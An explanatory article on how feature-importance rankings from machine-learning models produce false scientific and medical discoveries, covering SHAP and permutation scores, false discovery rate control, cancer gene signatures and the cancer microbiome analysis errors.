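# False discoveries in scientific and medical findings read from machine-learned models, and how statistical error control limits them

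## What counts as a false discovery when the finding comes from a fitted model?

Scientists use machine learning to make predictions and, increasingly, discoveries. To make a discovery, they train a model on data, identify which measurements its predictions depend on, and report the result as a finding about nature. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, give genetic markers of disease, physical laws and lesions in medical scans as examples. They also note that validating such a discovery is much harder than validating a prediction. Researchers can compare a predicted diagnosis with the real one, but they rarely have the true list of genes behind a disease to check a discovery against.

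A false discovery is a reported finding that is untrue, such as a "disease gene" that is unrelated to the disease. Statistical methods known as error control limit how often false discoveries happen or what share of reported findings they make up. These methods address errors from chance, from picking out the most striking of many results, and from using the same data twice. They do not address artefacts (patterns created by how someone collected or processed the data), confounding (a hidden common cause of the measurement and the outcome), or analyses that correctly answer the wrong question. They also require a precise statement of what would make a finding false, which findings from machine-learning models often lack.

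### From a prediction to a list of genes

Suppose a team measures the activity of ten thousand genes in the blood of patients and healthy volunteers, trains a model to tell the two groups apart, and publishes the twenty genes the model relies on most as "disease genes". In *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) worked through a real analysis of this type, using public data on 45 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 34 without. They trained a model on 55 of these people and tested it on the other 24. The model did very well, but Ng and colleagues warn that this result is probably misleading because the numbers are small. They then ranked the genes. Five of them had some earlier support in a public database of links between genes and diseases, but the database's order was roughly the reverse of the model's. The gene MGAT5,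 for example, stood out in the model but scored 0.002 out of 1 in the database.

Each gene's activity is a feature, or input variable, of the model. A fitted model is a prediction rule whose parameters an algorithm has learned from a particular dataset, here the data from the 55 people. An interpretation is a statement, derived from the fitted model, about what its predictions depend on. Most interpretations are based on an importance score, a number that measures how much the model relies on a feature and can be computed in many ways.

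Permutation importance shuffles one gene's values among the patients, which breaks the gene's link with the disease and with all the other genes. The score is how much the model's error then grows.

SHAP, the method Ng and colleagues used, scores genes with a rule from game theory. For each patient, it adds the genes one at a time and gives each gene the average change in the prediction when it is added, over all possible orders. Averaging the size of each gene's scores over all patients gives a ranking for the model as a whole.

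A gradient score is the slope of the model's output with respect to one feature, or how far the prediction moves when that feature changes a little. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so the slope for a feature is its weight.

None of these scores separates real importance from accidental importance. Even if none of ten thousand genes had any connection to the disease, there would still be twenty top-ranked genes, because some would score higher than others by chance. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, point out that the common practice of keeping the highest-ranked features does not control selection errors.

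Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the statement that a feature has no real effect or association of the kind claimed. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one in the data. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Power is the share of real effects that a procedure finds. It depends heavily on sample size, and Ng and colleagues caution that modest effects may take thousands of patients to detect. Complex models need special methods to produce valid p-values, but once those p-values are available, the same logic of error control applies.

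### Four claims behind one list

"No effect or association of the kind claimed" leaves open which kind. Someone who reports MGAT5 as a finding from the arthritis model could mean any of four things:

- This fitted model relies on MGAT5.
- The same algorithm, trained on new patients, would rely on MGAT5 again.
- The activity of MGAT5 is associated with rheumatoid arthritis in the population.
- Changing the activity of MGAT5 would change who gets rheumatoid arthritis, or how badly.

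Each has its own null hypothesis, and the same gene can be a true finding under one and a false finding under another.

Even a claim that is only about the fitted model can be wrong. SHAP has two versions, which differ in how they fill in values for features not yet included in the calculation. The interventional version ignores correlations between features, while the observational version keeps them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two on health-survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, but observational SHAP gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model does contain. It would be wrong to read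 that nonzero score as showing that the model uses body mass index.

Observational SHAP did better, however, when the aim was to learn about nature. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which gives most genes a weight of zero. Ranking the genes by observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list than ranking them by interventional SHAP. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop its neighbours. Observational SHAP gives some credit to those neighbours, which may include the gene that matters. This produces a better list of candidates for further study, but it also credits genes that are only correlated with the ones that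 matter, so it is a poor basis for declaring any one gene a discovery.

Researchers can test directly whether the same algorithm would pick the same features again. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeatedly split public datasets into training and test parts, refitted a range of popular models on each training part and compared the importance rankings. The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings, so good accuracy is no reason to expect the same twenty features to rank highest in a second sample. Since random splits of one dataset share many of the same people, rankings from new patients would probably agree even less. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because an artefact that affects every sample will produce the same wrong ranking each time.

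A claim that a gene is associated with the disease must also specify whether the association is marginal or conditional, because no single score can measure both. A marginal association means that knowing the gene's activity, and nothing else, improves the prediction. A conditional association means that the gene still improves the prediction when all the other features are already known. If it does not, the gene and the disease are conditionally independent given those features. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, which is a marginal question, or which ones the clinic has to measure to get the best prediction, which is a conditional question.

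Neither kind of association implies the other. Suppose one gene fully determines the outcome and a second gene is a noisy copy of the first. The second gene is marginally associated with the outcome, but it adds no information once the first is known. The reverse happens when a disease affects only the people who carry exactly one of two independent gene variants, each present in half the population. The two variants together predict the disease perfectly, even though neither is predictive by itself. This is an interaction, meaning that one feature's effect depends on the value of another, and a search for marginal associations would miss both variants.

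Popular importance scores do not separate a feature's marginal association with the outcome from what it adds to the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which influenced the outcome. SAGE, a relative of SHAP that measures contributions to a model's accuracy, gave the irrelevant feature a clearly non-zero score. The score correctly reflects marginal association, but reading it as evidence that the feature adds information would be a false discovery. A simulation in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) shows the same problem for a feature that shares a common cause with the outcome. Permutation importance is non-zero for both the feature and the cause, while a conditional score identifies only the cause as important.

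Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, argue that the conditional null hypothesis is better for science than the marginal one. Under the conditional version, a feature is null if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. They worry that when a few genes drive a disease and many others correlate with those few, a marginal test will report the correlated genes too. Geneticists often reply that a correlated variant is still useful, because neighbouring variants sit close together on the genome and so point to the right region. Candès and colleagues accept this, but object that the finding is then a region while the error rate still counts single variants, which can mislead badly. Conditional dependence is also substantially harder to estimate than marginal dependence, as *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for importance scores, notes.

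Neither kind of association shows what would happen if somebody intervened. Ng and colleagues give the familiar example of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood. People with high levels have more cardiovascular disease, but for a long time nobody knew whether the protein contributed to the disease or the disease raised the protein. Later studies that followed people over time found that the raised levels came first. That makes the protein a useful predictor, but it does not show that lowering the protein would protect anyone, since obesity, inactivity and diet also affect its level. For MGAT5, there is some evidence from intervention, which no importance score could have supplied, because mice without the gene develop signs of autoimmune disease.

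### Two hard cases: the duplicate and the suppressor

These definitions give odd answers in two situations that are common in real data.

A gene that really does predict the disease may appear twice in a dataset, perhaps because two probes on a chip measure the same molecule. Each copy adds nothing once the other is known, so both are null under the conditional definition. A perfect test would therefore leave the gene off the list, even though removing both copies would ruin the prediction. Candès and colleagues discuss a similar example with three features, any one of which can be computed from the other two, so all three count as null. A little independent noise in one of the features is enough for the definition to give sensible results again. In practice, however, two near-copies are very hard to tell apart, so a test will have little power to detect either.

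The usual solution is to rule out exact duplicates beforehand. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest removing repeated features or choosing one representative of each group. The finding is then about the group and should be reported that way.

Duplicates can also make an irrelevant feature look important. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that subtracts one copy of a feature from the other, so it always predicts zero. The outcome is unrelated to the feature and averages zero, so zero is the best possible prediction, with an expected squared error of 1. Shuffling one copy stops the two from cancelling and raises the expected error to 3. The feature therefore gets a permutation importance of 2, although the model's predictions never varied with it before the shuffling.

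A suppressor is a feature that improves the prediction without itself being associated with the outcome. It is the more troubling case, because cleaning the data does not remove it. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors that record brain activity. The first sensor picks up the brain signal of interest, Y, plus a disturbance, D, such as the heartbeat, so X1 = Y + D. The second picks up only the disturbance, so X2 = D. The best model is X1 − X2, which recovers Y exactly. It gives the two sensors weights of equal size, although X2 is a suppressor and is statistically independent of Y.

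Permutation importance is no more reliable than the weights here. Let Y be either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the heartbeat have a variance of 9. The intact model makes no errors. Shuffling X1 raises the mean squared error to 20, and shuffling X2 raises it to 18, so the sensor without signal scores almost as high as the one with it. A signal-free sensor can even rank above an informative one. In another example from the 2013 paper, the optimal model gives the signal-free channel twice the weight of the informative channel, although their correlations with the outcome are 0.04 and 0.83. Combining the two channels raises the correlation to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut, and who might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

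Later work from the same group showed that the problem affects a range of methods. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a range of scores in a two-feature problem. They found that gradients and permutation importance both credit the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) add SHAP and several other popular methods to the list of those that credit suppressors. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, so age will appear among the important features even though it is unrelated to the disease.

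Haufe and colleagues count the suppressor as a false discovery. They hold that a non-zero score should imply a marginal association with the outcome, and that a score without this property cannot serve scientific discovery. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead require that a feature score zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Under their rule the suppressor is a true discovery, because knowing D makes X1 far more informative about Y.

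The two answers disagree because they address different questions, and each is right for some uses. A clinic deciding what to measure should keep the suppressor, because the predictions get worse without it. A laboratory looking for the mechanism of a disease, or for a drug target, should not spend money on it, because changing D would not change Y. If a paper reports "important genes" without stating the null hypothesis, readers can't tell which of these uses the list supports.

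### Counting the false findings in a list

Once the null hypothesis is fixed, every finding in a list is either true or false. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of false findings in one reported list. If four of the twenty genes in a list are false findings, the FDP is 20%. An empty list has an FDP of zero by convention. Researchers cannot observe the FDP, because they do not know which findings are false, but they can control its average over imagined repetitions of the whole study, from collecting the data to publishing the list. This average is called the false discovery rate (FDR). The family-wise error rate, an older and stricter standard, is the probability that the list contains at least one false finding.

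A standard like this is necessary because studies run so many tests. If none of ten thousand genes had any connection with the disease, about 500 of them would have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error level by the number of tests. With ten tests and a level of 0.05, a p-value has to be at or below 0.005 to count as a finding, and the chance of any false finding is then at most ten times 0.005, or 5%. This limit holds however the tests depend on one another. With ten thousand genes, the cut-off becomes 0.000005, and many real effects will fail to meet it.

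Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the FDR instead. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × q / m, where m is the number of tests and q is the FDR the researcher will accept. It then finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below this cut-off, and reports that finding and all those ranked above it. Here it is for ten p-values with q = 0.05:

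| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.050 | no |

With no correction, a researcher would report the six findings with p-values below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four and Bonferroni keeps two.

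The moving cut-off keeps the estimated share of false findings within the limit. Ten true null hypotheses would produce, on average, 10 × 0.015 = 0.15 p-values at or below 0.015. Four findings lie at or below that value, so a cautious estimate of the false share is 0.15 / 4, just under 4%. Including the fifth finding, at 0.028, raises the estimate to 0.28 / 5, or 5.6%, which is over the limit. Because the procedure reports every finding up to the largest rank that passes, a finding can miss its own cut-off and still be reported. If the p-values at ranks 3 and 4 were 0.016 and 0.018, for example, the procedure would still report all four findings.

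The guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which makes the guarantee hold under any dependence. In this example, it would keep only the first finding.

An FDR of 5% is an average over studies, not the chance that a given finding is false. Within one list, a gene with a p-value of 0.001 is usually more likely to be a true finding than one with a p-value of 0.015, yet both appear under the same 5%. The average can also hide very uneven results. If a procedure reports nothing in 95 studies out of 100 and only false findings in the other five, its FDR is 5% even though every finding it reports is false. Real procedures are rarely that bad, but Candès and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem when tests are correlated, as they tend to be with genes.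 Many studies then find nothing, and the share of false findings in the others can be well above the stated rate.

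## Why do fitted models give weight to features that do not matter?

A learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data, and a feature can reduce those errors by chance. Unlike suppressors, pure noise does not improve predictions for new patients, yet it can still get weight in the model or a high importance score. Some of the causes are in the fitting, and others are in how researchers compute the score.

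### Chance correlations among thousands of candidates

Take a gene that has nothing to do with how severe a disease is. In a sample of n patients, its correlation with severity will not be exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 patients. A correlation of 0.4 would then be four standard deviations from zero and very unlikely for any one gene. With 10,000 such genes, though, a researcher who looks for the largest correlation should expect to find one about that big. The largest of p independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above the mean, so the largest chance correlation is roughly

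√(2 ln(p) / n).

For 10,000 genes and 100 patients, the formula gives 0.43, which is slightly too high. A more exact calculation puts the typical largest correlation, positive or negative, at about 0.39. The twentieth largest is still about 0.3, so a list of twenty "disease genes" can look convincing even when none is related to the disease.

The number of patients matters far more than the number of genes. Going from 10,000 genes to a million raises the formula's value from 0.43 to 0.53, while going from 100 patients to 1,000 cuts it from 0.43 to 0.14. Real genes correlate with one another, so 10,000 of them act like fewer independent candidates. This lowers the value very little, since even 1,000 independent candidates give 0.37.

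Many algorithms favour the features most strongly related to the outcome in the training data, so the noise genes with the strongest chance correlations are among the first to enter the model. If the model also contains some real signal, it can predict outcomes well for new patients and still include noise genes.

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, used measurements of proteins and of small molecules called metabolites from 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. They added between 100 and several thousand random features to the metabolite data, retrained a neural network, and ranked the real molecules by SHAP. The more random features they added, the less the ranking resembled the one from the original data. In one version of the network, accuracy on test samples stayed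 nearly perfect throughout, so it did not reveal that the ranking had changed. Changing the size of the network's layers sometimes helped and sometimes made the problem worse.

### Scores that favour some kinds of noise

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the patients. A tree repeatedly splits the patients into two groups, each time choosing the feature and split that best separate the outcomes. The forest's impurity importance, also called Gini importance, adds up how much each feature's splits improve this separation in the training data.

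Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested Gini importance on five features that had no relation to the outcome. One was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A fair score would rate all five alike. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of 120 cases each, it strongly favoured the continuous feature and the features with many categories.

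The cause is again a search over many candidates. There is only one way to divide two categories into two groups, but there are 7 ways to divide four, 511 to divide ten, and more than half a million to divide twenty. A feature with more possible splits has more chances to separate the outcomes by luck. Medical datasets often mix features that have few possible splits with features that have many, such as sex, age and a code for the hospital.

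Permutation importance did better in the same simulation. Its average was close to zero for all five features, but it varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so that feature is the most likely to get a misleadingly high or low score in any single study. Strobl and colleagues fixed both problems by using a different kind of tree, which does not favour features with many possible splits, and by drawing the resamples without replacement. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, later corrected the impurity score with almost no extra computing time.

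### Predictions for patients who cannot exist

Permutation importance has another problem when features are correlated. Shuffling one feature creates combinations that never occur in reality. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. After the shuffle, the model must predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. No training data constrain the predictions for pregnant men, so the importance score partly measures how the algorithm extrapolates.

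One of Hooker and Mentch's simulations shows how an irrelevant feature gets a high score this way. They fitted a random forest to 200 data points with two features that had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome depended only on the first feature, plus a little noise. Where there were data, the forest's predictions correctly did not vary with the second feature. But almost no points had one feature high and the other low, so in those regions the trees used averages from one end of the data or the other, and the predictions varied with both features. Shuffling the second feature moves many points into these regions, which changes the predictions a lot and makes the feature look important.

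In a larger simulation, with ten features and 2,000 observations, two correlated features each had the same true effect as each of three independent ones. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. A linear model ranked them correctly because the true relationship was linear, so the model extrapolated correctly.

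Shuffling is one cause, but Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that the trees also select correlated features too often as they are built. They proposed a conditional shuffle that takes the correlations into account. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, advise against any unrestricted shuffling and offer three replacements that reduce or remove the extrapolation it causes.

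Scrambling the outcomes, refitting the forest and checking that no feature stands out can miss this bias, because no feature matters once the outcomes are scrambled. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports simulations in which the ordinary permutation score was unbiased in that case, and inflated for correlated features only when some features did matter.

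### Equally good models with different rankings

Suppose one feature drives the outcome and a second is a near-copy of it. A model that uses only the first, a model that uses only the second and a model that averages the two will all predict almost equally well. The first feature's weight is 1, 0 or ½, depending on which model the algorithm produces. Statisticians call the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

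Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance over this whole set. If the lower end of the range is well above zero, every good model of that type needs the feature, but if it is near zero, at least one good model does without it. But this range describes one dataset, and Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, found that it can change considerably when researchers resample the data. Their method resamples the data many times, finds the good models each time, and reports how a feature's importance is distributed over all of them.

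Gradient boosting, a method widely used on medical data, is especially prone to arbitrary choices among correlated features. Each decision tree it builds corrects the errors of the trees before it. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), importance typically concentrates on whichever members of a correlated group the algorithm picks in its early splits. Models with different settings but similar accuracy can therefore produce very different feature rankings.

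Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking method can avoid this problem entirely, because none can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking reflects the model it describes, a stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. When two equally good models rely on features A and B in opposite orders, as happens with interchangeable features, a faithful ranking has to change when one model replaces the other, but a stable ranking must not. A complete ranking cannot avoid this conflict by declaring a tie.

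Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their solution is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%, and to report interchangeable features as tied instead of ranking every feature. Averaging removes the randomness of training, but it cannot remove a chance correlation in the patient data if all the models learn from the same patients.

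### What SHAP cannot show about a single prediction

These results concern the choice between models. A different theorem shows that SHAP can mislead even about one fixed model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the patient's own values. Both methods have two properties:

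- **Completeness:** the scores for one patient add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction over a reference group. For integrated gradients the reference is usually a single input.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a SHAP score can show how a prediction would change if one feature moved a little, for instance whether a patient's predicted risk would rise or fall with slightly higher blood pressure. With only one feature, the SHAP score is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. If the patient's predicted risk is 50% and the average is 30%, the score is +20 percentage points, whether the risk curve slopes up or down at the patient's blood pressure. Either slope is possible because the rest of the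 curve can take any shape that keeps the average at 30%.

The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. The reference group must include values outside the small range, and the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption. Then, for any score and any local behaviour, some model has both. A rule that uses only the score to decide between "rises" and "falls" is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Its worst-case true positive rate cannot exceed its worst-case false positive rate.

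This rules out some common readings of SHAP scores. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers made the second mistake, taking scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

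The theorem describes a worst case that real models may not reach, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables and three image collections. They used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Guesses based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random in almost every case. Simple gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

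All these methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model correctly, and a gradient still correctly describes the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, researchers can alter the input many times and observe the output. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the model can change, about 20,000 queries detected more than 90% of real sensitivities without any false alarms. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem covers only explanations of single predictions, so it does not directly apply to rankings that average SHAP scores over many patients.

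### Cancer gene lists

Cancer researchers had these problems long before SHAP existed. In the early 2000s, several teams measured gene activity in breast tumours and published lists of genes, called signatures, that predicted which patients would do badly. The signatures predicted fairly well but had few genes in common. In 2006, Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated that researchers would need data from thousands of patients to produce a stable list, while typical studies had a few hundred at most.

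Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer datasets into one of 1,372 samples, drew groups of different sizes, and developed a gene signature from each. With 600 samples, two signatures shared on average only 16.56% of their genes. If the overlap kept growing in proportion to sample size, two signatures would share half their genes at about 1,800 samples each. Their predictions were much more consistent. With only 300 samples, different signatures predicted the same outcome in 94.61% of cases.

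Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested whether a gene signature's link with survival is evidence about the biology it represents. Many papers had found genes that respond to some process in cells or animals, shown that these genes predict survival in patients, and concluded that the process matters in human cancer. Venet and colleagues applied the same reasoning to three signatures with no plausible connection to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival among 295 Dutch patients.

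They next compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. About 60% of the signatures failed to beat the best 5% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

Cell division explains the link between the signatures and survival, because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous and growth affects a large part of the genome. Venet and colleagues built a cell-division index from genes whose activity rises and falls with a known marker of division in healthy tissue. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index. Adjusting for the index removed almost all of the link between the signatures and survival, while adjusting for a shuffled version changed nothing. Leaving out the known cell-division genes did not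 solve the problem, because many other genes carry the same information.

Correcting for multiple tests would not have caught this error. Even at an FDR of 5%, 17% of all genes were associated with survival, and those associations were mostly real. The mistake was to test the null hypothesis "this signature is unrelated to survival" and then claim that a particular biological process drives the cancer. Venet and colleagues recommend testing whether a signature predicts survival better than random genes do.

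*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had modest effects, and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients without specifying in advance whether high activity should predict better or worse survival. It argues that a random signature that works in one group should fail in others. This is a fair criticism of the three examples but not of the wider result. In a second group of nearly 400 patients, about half of the 1,890 signatures in a database covering all of biomedicine were still associated with survival.

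Other cancers may behave differently from breast cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* generated more than five million random signatures for pancreatic cancer. Only 1,138 of them predicted outcomes in all three of the first patient groups, and none of those did so in a fourth. Testing in several groups screened out random signatures well in pancreatic cancer, whereas in breast cancer the shared signal from cell division helps them pass.

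### Rankings in recent medical studies

SHAP rankings are now common in some areas of medicine and rare in others. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. SHAP was the most common, and the usual result was a ranking of features for the whole model. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of models for kidney disease, found that only 16 of 169 studies used an explanation method, and seven of those used SHAP. These counts don't measure how many of the rankings are right.

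Several studies have measured how much the rankings change. When Claborne and colleagues retrained their network and changed only the random starting point, molecules at the top of one ranking sometimes fell below the middle of another. The runs also tended to disagree about which biological processes ranked in the top ten, so the network was not merely swapping molecules that belong to the same process.

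Similar instability appears in heart data. *Signal or noise?* compared neural networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in their random starting points. All were accurate, but their maps of which parts of the heartbeat mattered had an average correlation of just 0.52. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) combined many models fitted to data from the Framingham heart study. One ranked the two blood pressure measurements as the most important features, while some others ranked them at the bottom.

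Some rankings are much steadier. *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* compared SHAP rankings from three tree-based models and found correlations between 0.67 and 0.86, with close agreement on the top three features. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, the same five features stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamples of 165 training cases. But all the resamples came from the same children, so a chance pattern in that group could recur in most of the resamples.

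A study of hip fractures in Hong Kong shows how easily researchers can misread such results. Lai, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay*, used data on 7,605 patients to predict who would stay longer than 21 days. The top four features in their gradient boosting model were the patient's previous residence, walking ability, age and a cognitive test. The top four in their best neural network were two indicators of which hospital first treated the patient, the length of that first stay, and the cognitive test, which was the only feature on both lists.

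Lai and colleagues warn against drawing clinical conclusions from the rankings. They also report that no feature had a significant correlation with length of stay, but their table lists many correlations that are weak and highly significant. The strongest is for previous residence, at −0.27 with a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁶, but residence is not among the neural network's top four features. They suggest that rankings become trustworthy only when accuracy is close to 100%. Even that accuracy would not be enough, because Claborne and colleagues saw large changes in rank between networks that were nearly perfect on test data.

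Komatsu (2026), in *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, advises medical researchers to compare several models, put confidence intervals on importance scores, and treat the results as hypotheses. Komatsu argues that the usual standards of error control do not apply directly to exploratory work, and that reviewers should judge it by its stability, reproducibility and interpretability. But a biased score can be wrong in the same way every time. In the 2007 random forest simulation, Gini importance averaged over 1,000 separate datasets favoured the noise feature with 20 categories, so repeating the study would have tended to confirm the false finding.

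## Can a model predict almost perfectly and still yield a false finding?

Yes, a model can predict almost perfectly from a pattern that somebody accidentally created while preparing the data. Its most important features will then be the ones that contain that pattern. The best-documented example concerns microbes in tumours. In 2020, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* that most types of cancer have a characteristic mix of bacteria and viruses. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, blood and normal tissue. After quality checks they had 17,625 samples from 33 types of cancer, and found a microbial signature for 32 of them. Most of their models were between 95% and 100% accurate. The microbial DNA in patients' blood also seemed to reveal which cancer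 they had, which raised hopes of a blood test. According to Retraction Watch, the study was key to the founding of the company Micronoma.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

A sequencing machine records DNA as millions of short fragments, called reads. Nearly all the reads from a tumour are human, so Poore and colleagues took only those that did not match a human reference genome and compared them with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. This gave them a table of counts for 1,993 microbial genera in every sample.

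In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) re-examined the original reads for three cancers. Because the older human reference genomes were incomplete, between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample, on average, had been misclassified as non-human. The microbial database also included thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, many of which are known to contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. When human reads matched those stretches, the software counted those reads as bacterial.

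The original table listed 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads for one bladder tumour, but Gihawi and colleagues found only one read when they used a database of finished genomes. They then compared the tumour's reads with a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, finished and unfinished. About 1.4 million pairs of reads matched, and 98.1% of these also matched the human genome. Across 156 bladder samples, 98.5% of the original counts of ten or more were at least ten times too high.

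### A virus with no reads

Inflated counts alone do not explain the models' accuracy, because stray human DNA should look much the same in a lung tumour and a kidney tumour. The second error came later, during normalisation, in which researchers adjust the numbers to try to remove batch effects, the technical differences between samples from different laboratories. Poore and colleagues normalised their counts with a method named Voom-SNM and trained their models on the result.

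Hepandensovirus infects shrimp. In the raw counts, one of the 17,625 samples had two reads of it and the rest had none, including all 79 tumours of the adrenal gland's outer layer (adrenocortical carcinoma). After normalisation, 71 of these 79 tumours had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. A model that labels every sample at or below that value as adrenocortical carcinoma will identify 90% of these tumours and mislabel only 77 other samples. In the most strictly filtered version of the data, Hepandensovirus was the top feature for recognising this cancer.

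In head and neck cancer, the top feature in the same version was also a virus with no real signal. Mulikevirus had no reads in any of the 906 samples, but normalisation gave the normal tissue lower values than the tumours.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether such values were enough to produce accurate models. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so no algorithm could tell one sample from another using the raw counts. They replaced each zero with its normalised value and ran the original team's code on the resulting table for 32 cancers. The models had a median sensitivity of 94% (the share of tumours of the target type correctly identified) and a median specificity of 90% (the share of other tumours correctly rejected). For 14 of the 32 cancers, they did at least as well as the published models. The models must have learned to distinguish the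 cancers entirely from differences introduced by the normalisation.

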